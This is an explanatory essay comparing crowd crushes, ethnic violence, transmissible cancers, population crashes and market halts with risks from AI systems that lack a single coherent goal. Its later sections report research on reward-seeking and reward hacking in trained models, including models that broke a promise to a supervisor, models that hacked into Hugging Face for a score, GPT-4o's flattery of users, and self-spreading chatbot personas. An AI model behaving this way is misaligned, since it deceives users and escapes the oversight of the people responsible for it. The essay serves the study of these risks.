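In a loose crowd, people can steer around one another. Once the crowd is so dense that bodies touch, each person passes on pushes from the others. When several people lean the same way, their forces can add up, and a person against a wall may bear most of the total. That person cannot step back because the people behind have no room to move. Many victims suffocate because they cannot expand their chests to breathe.

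Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, analysed video of a crush that killed more than 300 pilgrims near Mecca on 12 January 2006. It happened on flat, fairly open ground in front of an entrance 44 metres wide. At 11:53 a.m. the smooth flow of people turned into stop-and-go waves. At 12:19 p.m. the crowd began to throw people about in all directions. Some stumbled, those behind could not stop, and those who fell became obstacles for others.

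Crowding led to more crowding because, above six people per square metre, the flow dropped to a third or less of its previous level and people arrived faster than they could leave. In some places the density rose above ten per square metre. Unlike cars in a traffic jam, which stop to avoid hitting one another, the pilgrims never completely stopped moving. Some pushed to gain space, as people naturally do when they are being crushed, and this made the movements more violent.

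Helbing and colleagues proposed a warning sign that they called "pressure", although it is not the force on people's bodies:

"pressure" = density × variance of velocity

Crowd pressure is high when people are tightly packed and moving at different speeds or in different directions. Before one crowd accident, violent movements began when the pressure passed 0.02 per second squared. The accident began when the pressure peaked. At the same place a year earlier, the pressure had not risen as high and there was no accident.

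Dense crowds can also move with surprising regularity. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, in four different years. More than 5,000 people pack into a square about 50 metres by 20. When the density reached about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in loops that each took about 18 seconds. Such a group can weigh more than ten tonnes.

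Nobody led these circular movements, and people had no signal to follow. The movements were as likely to go clockwise as anticlockwise, and they became faster when security staff split the crowd into two smaller crowds. Gu and colleagues explain them through friction with the ground and the confined space, without assuming anything about what people want. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) describes a simulation in which a simple link between the movements of people's legs and bodies produces similar loops.

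Such movements do not always lead to disaster. In *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, Gu and Guiselin note that the Pamplona ceremony has had no reported accidents. They suggest that this is because it is short and people come willingly, with some idea of the risks. But Gu and colleagues found the same loops in videos of the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, just before a crush that killed 21 people in 2010. They showed that the crowd's movements were periodic, although other researchers had described them as turbulent. Their method might therefore give some warning of a crush, but it would also give a false alarm at the Pamplona ceremony every year.

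Helbing and Mukerji (2012), in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, found no single cause of the Duisburg disaster. Visitors entered and left by the same tunnel and ramp. Keith Still calculated in an expert report that the ramp could safely take about 52,000 people an hour between the fences, while the organisers expected up to 145,000. But Helbing and Mukerji point out that far fewer came than expected, and that no queue formed at the narrowest point. Music floats slowed people at the top of the ramp, the organisers and police had trouble communicating, and a narrow staircase looked like a way out. As people pushed towards it, those further back could not see what was happening in front.

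The organisers in Duisburg had a safety plan, and more than 3,000 police officers were on duty. The disaster resulted from a combination of many decisions, none of which had to be malicious.

### The Itaewon crush

At about 10:15 p.m. on 29 October 2022, a Halloween crowd became jammed in an alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The alley was about 4 metres wide, according to Asia Economy's *Itaewon Disaster National Investigation Report*. The death toll from the crush was 159 until June 2026, when the government added a bar owner who had helped with the rescue and died later, as Han (2026) reports in *Itaewon crowd crush death toll rises to 160*.

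Some people at first suspected that individuals in the crowd, including someone in a rabbit-ear headband, had caused the crush on purpose. In January 2023, police concluded that these suspicions had no direct connection to the cause. Jo and Choi, in *Special Investigation Headquarters Concludes "Overlap of Negligence Among Agencies" in Itaewon Disaster*, report that investigators instead blamed the combined negligence of the police, local government, fire service and transport corporation. The investigators referred 23 people to prosecutors under a legal doctrine that can hold people jointly responsible for negligence even if they did not conspire. A court later acquitted the former chief of the Seoul police, the most senior police officer to face trial, according to ABC News' *South Korean court acquits former police chief over deadly crowd crush*.

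*We Might Be Crushed to Death* (Park, 2026) summarises the interim findings that a special commission published in October 2026. Of the 120 police officers in the area, 49 were narcotics detectives, and there was no crowd-control unit. People made 11 emergency calls that night, and the first caller warned that people might be crushed to death. The police said they had responded to four of the calls, but the commission found that they had sent no one in response to any of them. The fire service set up its emergency control centre 58 minutes after the first call it received. The commission thought that a proper rescue might have saved some of the victims.

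Police were scarce partly because they were busy with rallies near the presidential office, according to a government task force quoted in Asia Economy's *No Security Deployed in Itaewon Due to Presidential Office Rally Management*. Two of the five people assigned to the district's situation room were out removing flyers from a wall. A colleague who stayed behind took calls about the crush but did nothing until the interior ministry sent an alert.

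These findings explain why nobody prevented the crush or responded quickly, but they do not suggest that anybody wanted it. People went to Itaewon to enjoy themselves, and once they were in the alley, many could no longer control where they went. Their goals may have been consistent, but that did not help them. A crush therefore differs from a bank run or a riot, where the harm continues only as long as people choose to take part.

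Crowd crushes develop mainly through positive feedback, because crowding slows people down and so causes more crowding. The critical density is a physical limit rather than a threshold in Granovetter's sense. The deaths are irreversible, but a crush can only kill people who are in the same place. The deadliest on record, near Mecca in 2015, killed more than 2,000 people by news agencies' counts.

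### Organisers behind ethnic riots

Some mass violence has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Research on the deadliest cases usually finds organisers, although politicians and journalists often describe such violence as a spontaneous outburst of anger or old hatred. If these cases had been leaderless, they would be much stronger evidence that a catastrophe does not require a planner.

The political scientist Paul Brass spent decades studying riots between Hindus and Muslims in India, especially in the city of Aligarh. In *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003), he describes "institutionalized riot systems", networks of people who keep tensions alive and can turn a quarrel or an accident into a riot when it suits them politically. Brass thinks calling a riot spontaneous helps these people escape blame.

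Steven Wilkinson, in *Votes and Violence* (2004), asks why some Indian states have far fewer riots than others. State governments control the police, who can usually stop a riot if ordered to. Wilkinson found that governments were more likely to give those orders when they needed minorities' votes. This comparison is valuable because it includes places where violence did not break out.

The killing of Sikhs in Delhi in 1984 shows how both accounts can apply to the same event. It began after two Sikh bodyguards assassinated the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. The official death toll in the city was more than 2,700. An official inquiry concluded in 2005 that an angry outburst had turned into organised killing, and that attackers had received weapons and fuel.

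Donald Horowitz compared about 150 riots in *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001) and argued that many needed only a little organisation. But he also found that rioters were usually confident that the authorities would not punish them.

Granovetter's model helps to explain how a little organisation can produce a large riot. An organiser can supply the missing person with a threshold of 1, or hire several instigators. Police who deliberately ignore the violence reduce the risk of arrest, which lowers everybody's threshold. Most of the people who then join don't need to know about any plan.

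### Rwanda and the partition of India

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Officials directed the killing, though early news reports often described it as tribal chaos. In *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), Alison Des Forges documented the officials' role, the militias, the lists of targets and the distribution of weapons.

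Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) and estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. Most interviewees did not describe a long-standing hatred of Tutsis. They more often mentioned fear during the civil war and pressure from other Hutus, including local leaders who came to recruit them. They may have been shifting blame, but the course of events also suggests that leaders mattered. The prefect of Butare, in the south, opposed the killing, and most of it began there only after the government dismissed him.

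Leaders who decide during a war to destroy a group, and who use the state to do it, are planners in the relevant sense, even if nobody worked out the whole genocide years in advance. Straus thinks that hardliners escalated the violence as they fought to keep power. In 2008, a United Nations tribunal convicted Théoneste Bagosora, a senior defence official, of genocide, but did not find it proven that he had conspired to commit it before the killing began.

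The violence during the partition of India in 1947 is a better candidate for a leaderless catastrophe. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to more than a million, and the authorities lost control of large areas. But organisation seems to have mattered there too. Saumitra Jha and Steven Wilkinson (2012) compared districts whose soldiers in the British army had seen different amounts of combat during the Second World War, largely by chance. Ethnic cleansing was more extensive where local men had more combat experience, which suggests that skills learned in the army helped them organise it. The study does not show how much of the killing would have happened without those skills.

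People who take part in mass violence may be acting consistently, out of fear, ambition or hatred. Unlike a bank run or a crush, the violence as a whole often serves a goal, at least for the people who organise it. Some people join once enough others have, and their joining draws in more, but in Rwanda many took part because they were ordered or coerced. The harm there was irreversible and affected a whole society, so it was a catastrophe, unlike any single riot or crowd crush.

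The largest death tolls usually involved planning by someone, which greatly weakens the comparison with incoherent AI. In riots and crowd crushes, people do kill one another without a common goal, but far fewer die. Genocide is better evidence for a different danger, in which a few planners use many people who do not share their aims.

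## Checking whether the damage stops by itself

A bank run ends when the bank has no cash left, and a cancer normally dies with the patient. Cases like these suggest a reassuring argument about incoherent AI. A process with no planner to foresee shortages is self-limiting, meaning that it grows until it has destroyed what it needs to continue, and then ends. People might only have to outlast such a process, whereas they would have to defeat a planner, which could ration its supplies or find new ones before the old ones ran out.

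How reassuring this is depends on what stops the process, and when:

- An early limit acts before there is serious harm, as when immune cells destroy a tumour that is still tiny.
- A late limit acts only by way of the harm, as when a cancer kills the body it lives in.
- A built limit is one that people have created, such as deposit insurance.

The argument that the damage will stop by itself relies on limits that take effect late, so the harm could still be large before it ends. The argument also assumes that the process depends on what it destroys, which isn't always true. Brown tree snakes still live on Guam, although nearly all the forest birds they ate are gone.

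### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Mansur and Greaves note that early limits, including physical barriers between tissues, stop most potential cancers. Cells that leave an established tumour also often fail to form large tumours elsewhere. In *Eco‐oncology*, Reynolds, Oli and Oli (2020) note that patients can have many tiny clusters of cancer cells in other organs that never grow into larger tumours.

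If the early limits fail and treatment does not work, the cancer usually ends only when the patient dies. A few cancers have outlived their original hosts because their cells can pass from one animal to another. According to *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression reveals early influence*, there are eleven such cancers, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and bivalves such as clams and mussels.

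The dog cancer spreads mainly through mating. It started in a single dog and has survived by moving to new dogs. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* puts its age at 4,000 to 8,500 years, while *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* gives about 11,000. At least five times, the cancer cells have also taken in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, from their host dogs.

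The dog cancer now occurs worldwide, but it usually shrinks away after three to nine months. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, it seldom kills dogs unless they are puppies or have weak immune systems. Its mildness may be one reason it has lasted so long, since surviving dogs can infect others. People have also limited its spread in some places. *Canine Transmissible Venereal Tumor* reports that strict control of dog populations has nearly eliminated locally acquired cases in Western Europe.

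Tasmanian devils have fared much worse. Scientists first recorded a contagious facial cancer among them in 1996. Devils spread it by biting one another, and it kills almost every animal that catches it. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that numbers fell by an average of 77 percent at nine infected sites. *Complex associations* puts the loss across the whole population at 68 percent.

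A disease that needs crowded hosts to spread will fade as they die. But Tasmanian devils seek one another out to mate, and they bite when they do, so the cancer can keep spreading even when few animals are left. Early models therefore predicted that the cancer would wipe out the devils.

It has not done so, and the devils seem to be adapting. Epstein, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils*, found similar genetic changes in separate populations. *Darwin, the devil, and the management of transmissible cancers* adds that these changes appeared within four to six generations, in regions of the genome linked to immunity and cancer. They coincided with the end of the decline in those places. Another study found no significant genetic difference across the devils' range, so the extent of the adaptation is uncertain. But researchers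 have seen more and more tumours shrink without treatment.

The cancer is spreading more slowly as well. Storfer and colleagues report that in two of its surviving lines, each case now leads to about one new case, down from about 3.5. Critics showed that the original analysis had overestimated the cancer's mutation rate, but a reanalysis still found the slowdown. Changes in behaviour may also slow the spread, because sick devils mix less with others, and females in depleted populations have smaller ranges that overlap less.

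Storfer and colleagues consider extinction unlikely but doubt that the devils will return to their former numbers. The risk of extinction is still substantial. In one set of simulations covering about 100 years, the devils died out 21 percent of the time, and in a later model they had a 23 percent chance of dying out over the same number of generations. A second contagious cancer has also appeared, and nobody yet knows how dangerous it is.

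If the devils have adapted, they did so because the cancer killed the more vulnerable animals, so this limit also acts late. The most important point for AI is that the host's death no longer limited the cancer once it could move to another host. Software can move between machines far more easily than cancer cells move between animals, so an AI process that ruined the company it started in would not necessarily end with that company.

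### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944, the US Coast Guard took 29 reindeer to St Matthew, a remote island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for 19 men at a navigation station. The men soon left without shooting any. The island had plenty of lichen and no wolves, and the herd grew by about 32 percent a year:

| Year | Reindeer |
|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 |
| 1957 | 1,350 |
| 1963 | 6,000 |
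| 1966 | 42 |

The biologist David Klein found reindeer skeletons scattered across the tundra in 1966. The only male among the 42 survivors probably could not breed. UAF Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports that the herd later died out.

Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968) made the herd a standard example of animals that outgrow their food supply. In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, Miller, Barry and Calvert argue that the weather killed the reindeer. The herd was still growing by about 28 percent a year just before the crash, and there were about 60 calves for every 100 adult females in both 1957 and 1963. Klein had reported a drop from 75 in 1957, but that figure seems to have come from the wrong sample.

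Miller and colleagues argue that a food shortage would have caused several years of decline, whereas almost the whole herd apparently died in the winter of 1963–64. That winter was exceptionally severe. Caribou in the Canadian Arctic have also crashed in bad winters, even at densities below one animal per square kilometre, compared with about 18 on St Matthew.

Klein later studied the weather records with two climatologists. They concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the reindeer off from food that was already depleted. The weather therefore probably determined when the herd crashed, but researchers still dispute how much overgrazing contributed. The reindeer are a poor example of a self-limiting process, because in a milder winter they might have gone on multiplying and stripping the island of lichen.

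### How a delay leads to overshoot

Populations can still outgrow their food in the way the standard account describes, and a delay is enough to cause it. Suppose an island can support 1,000 animals, and their number grows by half each year when food is plentiful. Growth slows as food runs short, but the shortage reflects how many animals were grazing d years earlier, because plants take time to decline. If N(t) is the number of animals in year t, then:

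N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1.5 − 0.5 × N(t − d) ÷ 1,000)

Here is what happens to 100 animals on an ungrazed island, with no delay and with a delay of three years:

| Year | No delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 392 | 489 |
| 8 | 845 | 1,617 |
| 10 | 951 | 1,892 |
| 12 | 987 | 1,120 |
| 14 | 997 | 353 |
| 16 | 999 | 229 |

Without a delay, the check limits growth early, and the population levels off at what the island can support. With the same check delayed by three years, the population reaches nearly twice that number and then falls by 88 percent. With a four-year delay, it peaks at about 2,730 and falls to three. The numbers are invented, but they show that a limit that is certain to take effect can still come too late to prevent a collapse.

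### How often invasions collapse

*Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, by Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, lists delays of this kind among many possible reasons why an invasive species might boom and then collapse. Some invaders also make their surroundings less suitable for themselves. A cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary spread for five years and then declined, as sediment built up around it and the tide covered it for less time.

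*Now you See them, Now you don't!* (Simberloff and Gibbons, 2004) found that invasive populations collapse dramatically only occasionally. If most did, it might be best to leave them alone. A few species, such as the giant African snail and Canadian pondweed, collapse repeatedly, but some crashes that looked spontaneous were probably caused by competitors that people had introduced later. Other ecologists think collapses are common, and a 2016 study by Aagaard and Lockwood found many among introduced birds.

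Strayer and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to a shortage of long-term data and partly to how researchers measure a collapse. The usual method compares the highest count with a later low one, but any fluctuating population will have lower counts after its highest one. In simulations, the method often found a collapse in populations that were not declining, which suggests that some reported collapses never happened.

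Even a strong check on an invader may not reduce its numbers. In the Hudson River, the death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46 percent a year to more than 99 percent over two decades, partly because native crabs were eating more of them. The population did not shrink, because enough young mussels replaced those that died. In much of the Great Lakes, quagga mussels, a related invader, replaced zebra mussels. The total number of invading mussels rose, and so did their effect on the lakes.

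Both reviews advise against waiting for an invader to collapse. Simberloff and Gibbons point out that it may do lasting damage first.

### Crashes that recover and crashes that don't

A financial bubble, in which people buy something mainly because they expect its price to keep rising, has to end when it runs out of new buyers. Much of the harm comes when the bubble bursts, especially to people who bought late with borrowed money. The crash also stops by itself, because sellers eventually have nothing left to sell and low prices attract buyers, but prices may fall a long way first.

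The flash crash of 2010 reversed within the hour because there was no bad news to justify it. In late February 2020, American share prices began to fall in response to real bad news, the spread of Covid-19. The exchanges' review, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), gives a day-by-day account. Central banks promised at the end of February to support markets, and on 15 March the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero. The S&P 500 index still lost 12 percent the next day and was falling again on 20 March.

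On four days that March, the index fell 7 percent from the previous day's close, a drop that automatically stops all trading in American shares for 15 minutes. Exchanges had introduced such halts after the 1987 crash. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the four halts had calmed the market and done no harm, because second-to-second price swings soon subsided when trading resumed.

This is weak evidence, because the group consisted of exchanges and an industry regulator, with trading firms as advisers, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt. On three of the four days, the index ended below the level that had triggered the halt. The first halt, on 27 October 1997, did not stop the fall either. Trading paused for half an hour when the Dow was down 350 points. After trading resumed, it was soon down 554, which set off a second halt.

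Trading halts may even make investors sell sooner. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt. As prices approach the threshold that triggers one, these investors sell early, which pushes prices closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In stock-index futures data from 2013 to 2020, prices did become more volatile and trading heavier as the market neared a halt.

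China's experience seems to fit the magnet effect. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading after a fall of only 5 percent. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* recounts that the rule stopped trading on two of its first four days and that the authorities quickly abolished it. Chen thinks the threshold was too tight for such a volatile market. But WFE, a trade body for exchanges, found that American traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020, which is not what the magnet effect predicts.

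Pauses in single shares are much more common, so researchers can study them in more detail, but their results conflict:

- Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied pauses that American exchanges introduced after the flash crash. The pauses helped traders work out what a share was worth, but prices became more volatile afterwards.
- Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found that prices in the European Union were less volatile after a halt, but that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was wider.
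- Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that pauses in Tokyo reduced volatility and narrowed this gap. Tokyo sets its triggers in yen, so similar percentage falls can stop trading in one share and not in another, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of a pause. The benefit was limited for very volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

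Pausing trading in individual shares can therefore help, at least under some rules. The case for halting a whole market is weaker, because such halts have been rare and because a pause can't remove a real reason to sell, though it can correct a mistake.

### What the limits would require of an AI process

All the processes in the comparison have limits, but few have one that reliably acts early:

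| Process | Early limit | Late limit | Built limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cancer | Immune cells and controls on division | The patient dies | Surgery and drugs |
| Devils' facial cancer | Little sign of one | Vulnerable devils die and hardier ones breed | No vaccine yet |
| Invasive species | Many introduced species die out or stay scarce | Food or prey runs short | Cargo searches and trapping |
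| Market crash | Buyers step in after a small fall | Prices fall far enough to attract buyers | Trading halts and emergency lending |
| Bank run | A strong bank can borrow enough to pay | The bank runs out of cash | Deposit insurance |
| Riot | Nobody has the next threshold | Everyone willing to join has joined | Policing |
| Crowd crush | People still have room to steer | None until people can get out | Limits on entry |

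An early limit on an AI process would have to make harmful behaviour fail while it was still small, and incoherence can do this. An agent that deletes its own working files, or uses up its computing budget on useless work, may stop before it does much damage to anyone else. This is a good reason to think that some incoherent systems would be safer than coherent ones, but it applies only to faults that disable the agent itself. An agent that deleted other people's files but not its own could keep doing damage.

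A late limit would work only if the AI process depended on something it was damaging, such as electricity, data centres or paying customers, and had no substitute for it. A process that wrecked a society's power supply would probably stop when its computers lost power, but the catastrophe might already have happened. Delay would make this worse, because a company that found out about its agents' mistakes only months later might by then have thousands more agents making them.

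Limits that people impose need either someone to notice the problem in time or an automatic rule, such as the five-second trading pause in the 2010 flash crash. They may be easier to impose on a process without a planner, because the process as a whole can't prepare for them, though its parts might. Traders who expect a halt may sell early, and AI agents that expected a shutdown at some threshold might rush to finish their tasks first. Deposit insurance avoids this problem by removing depositors' reason to run on a bank, and a limit on AI agents would be safer if it similarly removed their reason to rush.

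## Checking whether selection and competition act on AI systems

Cancer is a useful comparison for AI only if selection acts on AI systems as it does on tumour cells. That would require variation, copying and unequal survival. Selection might act on the behaviours a model produces during training, on the models and products that companies sell, or on the texts and chatbot personas that people pass on.

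### How traits spread during training

Language models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Each update changes how common each kind of attempt is, much as each generation of cells changes how common each kind of cell is, although attempts don't reproduce.

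Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that both processes fit an equation that George Price published for evolutionary biology in 1970. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it does not. Let w be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then:

change in the trait's frequency = average of (w × s) − average of s

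Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers agree with the user. An update makes those answers 1.15 times as likely and all the others 0.9 times as likely. The average of w × s is 0.4 × 1.15, or 0.46, so the trait's frequency rises from 40 to 46 percent.

A trait that the grader doesn't reward will still spread if the answers that have it tend to score well for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In their simulation, which had 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward did not depend on the traits, but traits that were associated with good answers spread and those associated with bad answers declined.

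Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was correct 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The researchers measured how much incorrect suggestions could sway the model, and the equation closely tracked how this changed over 100 updates.

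The match is less impressive than it sounds. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that Price's equation is a form of accounting, not a law about what will evolve. Soubki and colleagues needed to know each answer's probability after the update, so they were explaining a change that had already happened.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. It starts with a model that has learned to imitate example answers but has not yet had reinforcement learning. How common a behaviour is at that stage, together with how much better it scores than the alternatives, gave more accurate predictions of how it would spread. The rule for each batch of training is:

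gain in log-weight = constant × share of answers with the behaviour × average advantage

A behaviour's log-weight is the logarithm of its weight in the model's choices. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 10 percent of answers gains a hundred times as much log-weight per batch as one that appears in 0.1 percent. A variant in a tumour grows by the same proportion each generation however rare it is, so rare behaviours have more trouble starting to spread in training than rare variants do in a tumour. A behaviour that the model never shows cannot spread. Training of this kind, like cancer, mostly brings out abilities that are already there.

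### Training that produces a goal

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One trait that might spread is reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will score highly and doing that. A separate post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

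To see why variety would matter, suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for getting a high score. Each trick helps in only 1 percent of the training, but working out what the grader rewards may help in all of it. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that steered a boat in circles because this earned points. The program was hacking its reward but had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects a competent grader to check its work.

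*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure the tendency, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The measure was:

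grader gap = use of the style when the grader prefers it − use of the style when the developer prefers it

If the first copy used the style 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing the grader with the developer matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might generalize it to everybody.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. The gap stayed small when the choice was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer.

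The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finished work.

A test on a model known to hack its rewards supports the method. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to do this, and its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But the o3 result comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

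Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, nevertheless thinks that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models pursuing a high score hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act. Højmark and colleagues also list several recent models that reasoned about their graders during training without special prompting. Reward-seeking is therefore a serious possibility for today's most capable models, but the failure on Olmo 3 suggests that it depends on the model or on how developers train it.

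A reward-seeking model is fairly coherent. It could be trying to please the grader both when it writes honest reports and when it falsifies them, even if its aims seem to have changed. So selection among behaviours, which has no goal, can produce a model that has one. Selection in a tumour produces many competing cells, whereas training reshapes a single system. If that system ends up with a consistent goal, the danger is the one Bostrom and Carlsmith describe, and the comparison with cancer no longer applies.

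Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as seeking reward, and that they carry different risks.

### Competition among companies

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Some policies may seek influence, and these would score well because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Attempts to remove them might miss the ones that are best at seeming helpful.

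Christiano compared these policies to the greedy patterns that arise in ecosystems and competitive economies. In the worst case, a war or a cyberattack would cause many automated systems to fail together, and people could not regain control. The selection has no goal, but in his account it favours policies that plan. His argument is therefore about how coherent, dangerous systems might arise, and it does not support the idea that incoherent ones could do the same harm.

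Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue in much the same way whichever agents take part. If one agent stops, another takes its place.

In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management because automated companies decide faster, and those that keep people in charge lose business. The automated companies soon trade mainly with one another and gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Any company that limited its use of these resources would lose its customers to one that didn't.

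Dan Hendrycks compares AI development with evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, new ones keep much of what earlier ones had, and the more successful ones spread. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and ignore scruples when this helps them get ahead. He calls such systems selfish in the sense that biologists call genes selfish, which doesn't require selfish feelings.

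*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, that dependence would weaken. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to listen to voters and more reason to help the companies automate further. People could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system were selfish or tried to take that control from them.

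The scenarios that Critch and Kulveit et al. describe are structured more like bank runs than tumours. Each company acts sensibly by its own standards, no goal guides the whole, and each step gives others a reason to follow. The scenarios also involve harm to a whole society, a scale that none of the leaderless cases from biology or finance reached. But nothing like this has happened yet, so they are forecasts, and no past case shows that they are possible.

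The weakest step is the assumption that people would see the harm and still be unable to stop it. Governments have changed everyone's incentives at once before, as with deposit insurance. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that such rules come from governments that need their citizens, and that they expect this need to fade. How convincing this answer is depends largely on whether governments would act while they still needed their citizens.

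### Breeding and competition between breeders

An essay published by Human Progress argues, in reply to Hendrycks, that AI development looks much more like the breeding of domestic animals than natural selection. Developers decide which systems get to "reproduce", and they choose friendly, cooperative and obedient ones. On this view, people expect machines to want to survive because, until recently, every goal-directed creature they knew was a product of natural selection. A chess program, for example, tries to win but won't resist being switched off one move before checkmate.

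There is some evidence that developers can select for good behaviour. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model in chosen traits, including honesty and openness to correction. Its paper, *beneficial rl*, reports that this model outperformed one given the same amount of computing but not this training on over 80 percent of more than 50 independent benchmarks.

However, breeders also change traits they did not select for. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's remark that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will "almost certainly modify unintentionally" other parts of the animal. Similarly, a developer who rewards correct answers may get a model that accepts users' suggestions too readily. The essay also assumes that developers can write limits into a system's goals, such as never resisting shutdown. With current methods, developers reward behaviour and then have to find out what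 goal, if any, the model has learned. The results on o3 show why good behaviour during grading may not reveal this.

Breeders also compete with one another. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, the safety team had warned about the flattery, but people who tested the model came back more often. The post was written partly with AI and is a weak source for what happened inside the company, but OpenAI did withdraw the update within days after users complained. Market pressure can favour a trait that nobody would choose on its merits, but a breeder can remove the trait if it is as easy to spot as flattery.

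The Human Progress essay concedes that AI systems could "go feral" if they escaped their breeders' control and began to copy and recombine themselves. It expects that after millions of rounds of selection they would be as hardy as weeds and would resist being switched off, and it suggests a ban on self-replicating AI. So its disagreement with Hendrycks is mainly about whether developers have already lost control of the selection. Developers still choose what to train and sell, but their competitors influence those choices, which supports a weaker but still worrying version of Hendrycks's argument.

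### Personas that people pass on

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what people did after becoming deeply involved with chatbots. Many of them were posting on behalf of AI personas. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the personas claimed to be sentient and were preoccupied with quasi-religious ideas about recursion and "The Spiral".

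These Spiral Personas led users to do things that produced more of them. According to *Persona Parasitology*, they spread between users and between models, partly through texts known as seeds and spores. Pasting one of these texts into a new conversation may produce a similar persona. Lopez judged most of the cases parasitic, but considered many fairly benign and found that psychosis was the exception.

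If personas spread in this way, selection could in principle act on them. Texts that users wanted to share would reach more conversations, whether or not any model intended this. The harm might also be partly self-limiting. The contagious dog cancer has lasted for thousands of years, perhaps because most of its hosts survive. Similarly, a persona that its users enjoyed might outlast one that ruined their lives.

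But the evidence that this is happening is weak. Lopez could find only people who posted in public, so nobody knows how many others saw a seed text and ignored it, or tried it and got an ordinary answer. A reader commenting under Lopez's post also questions the word "parasitic", because users who believe a persona is sentient may be trying to help a fellow being. Users acting out of misguided altruism would still spread the texts, but their beliefs would explain the spread just as well as anything in the texts does.

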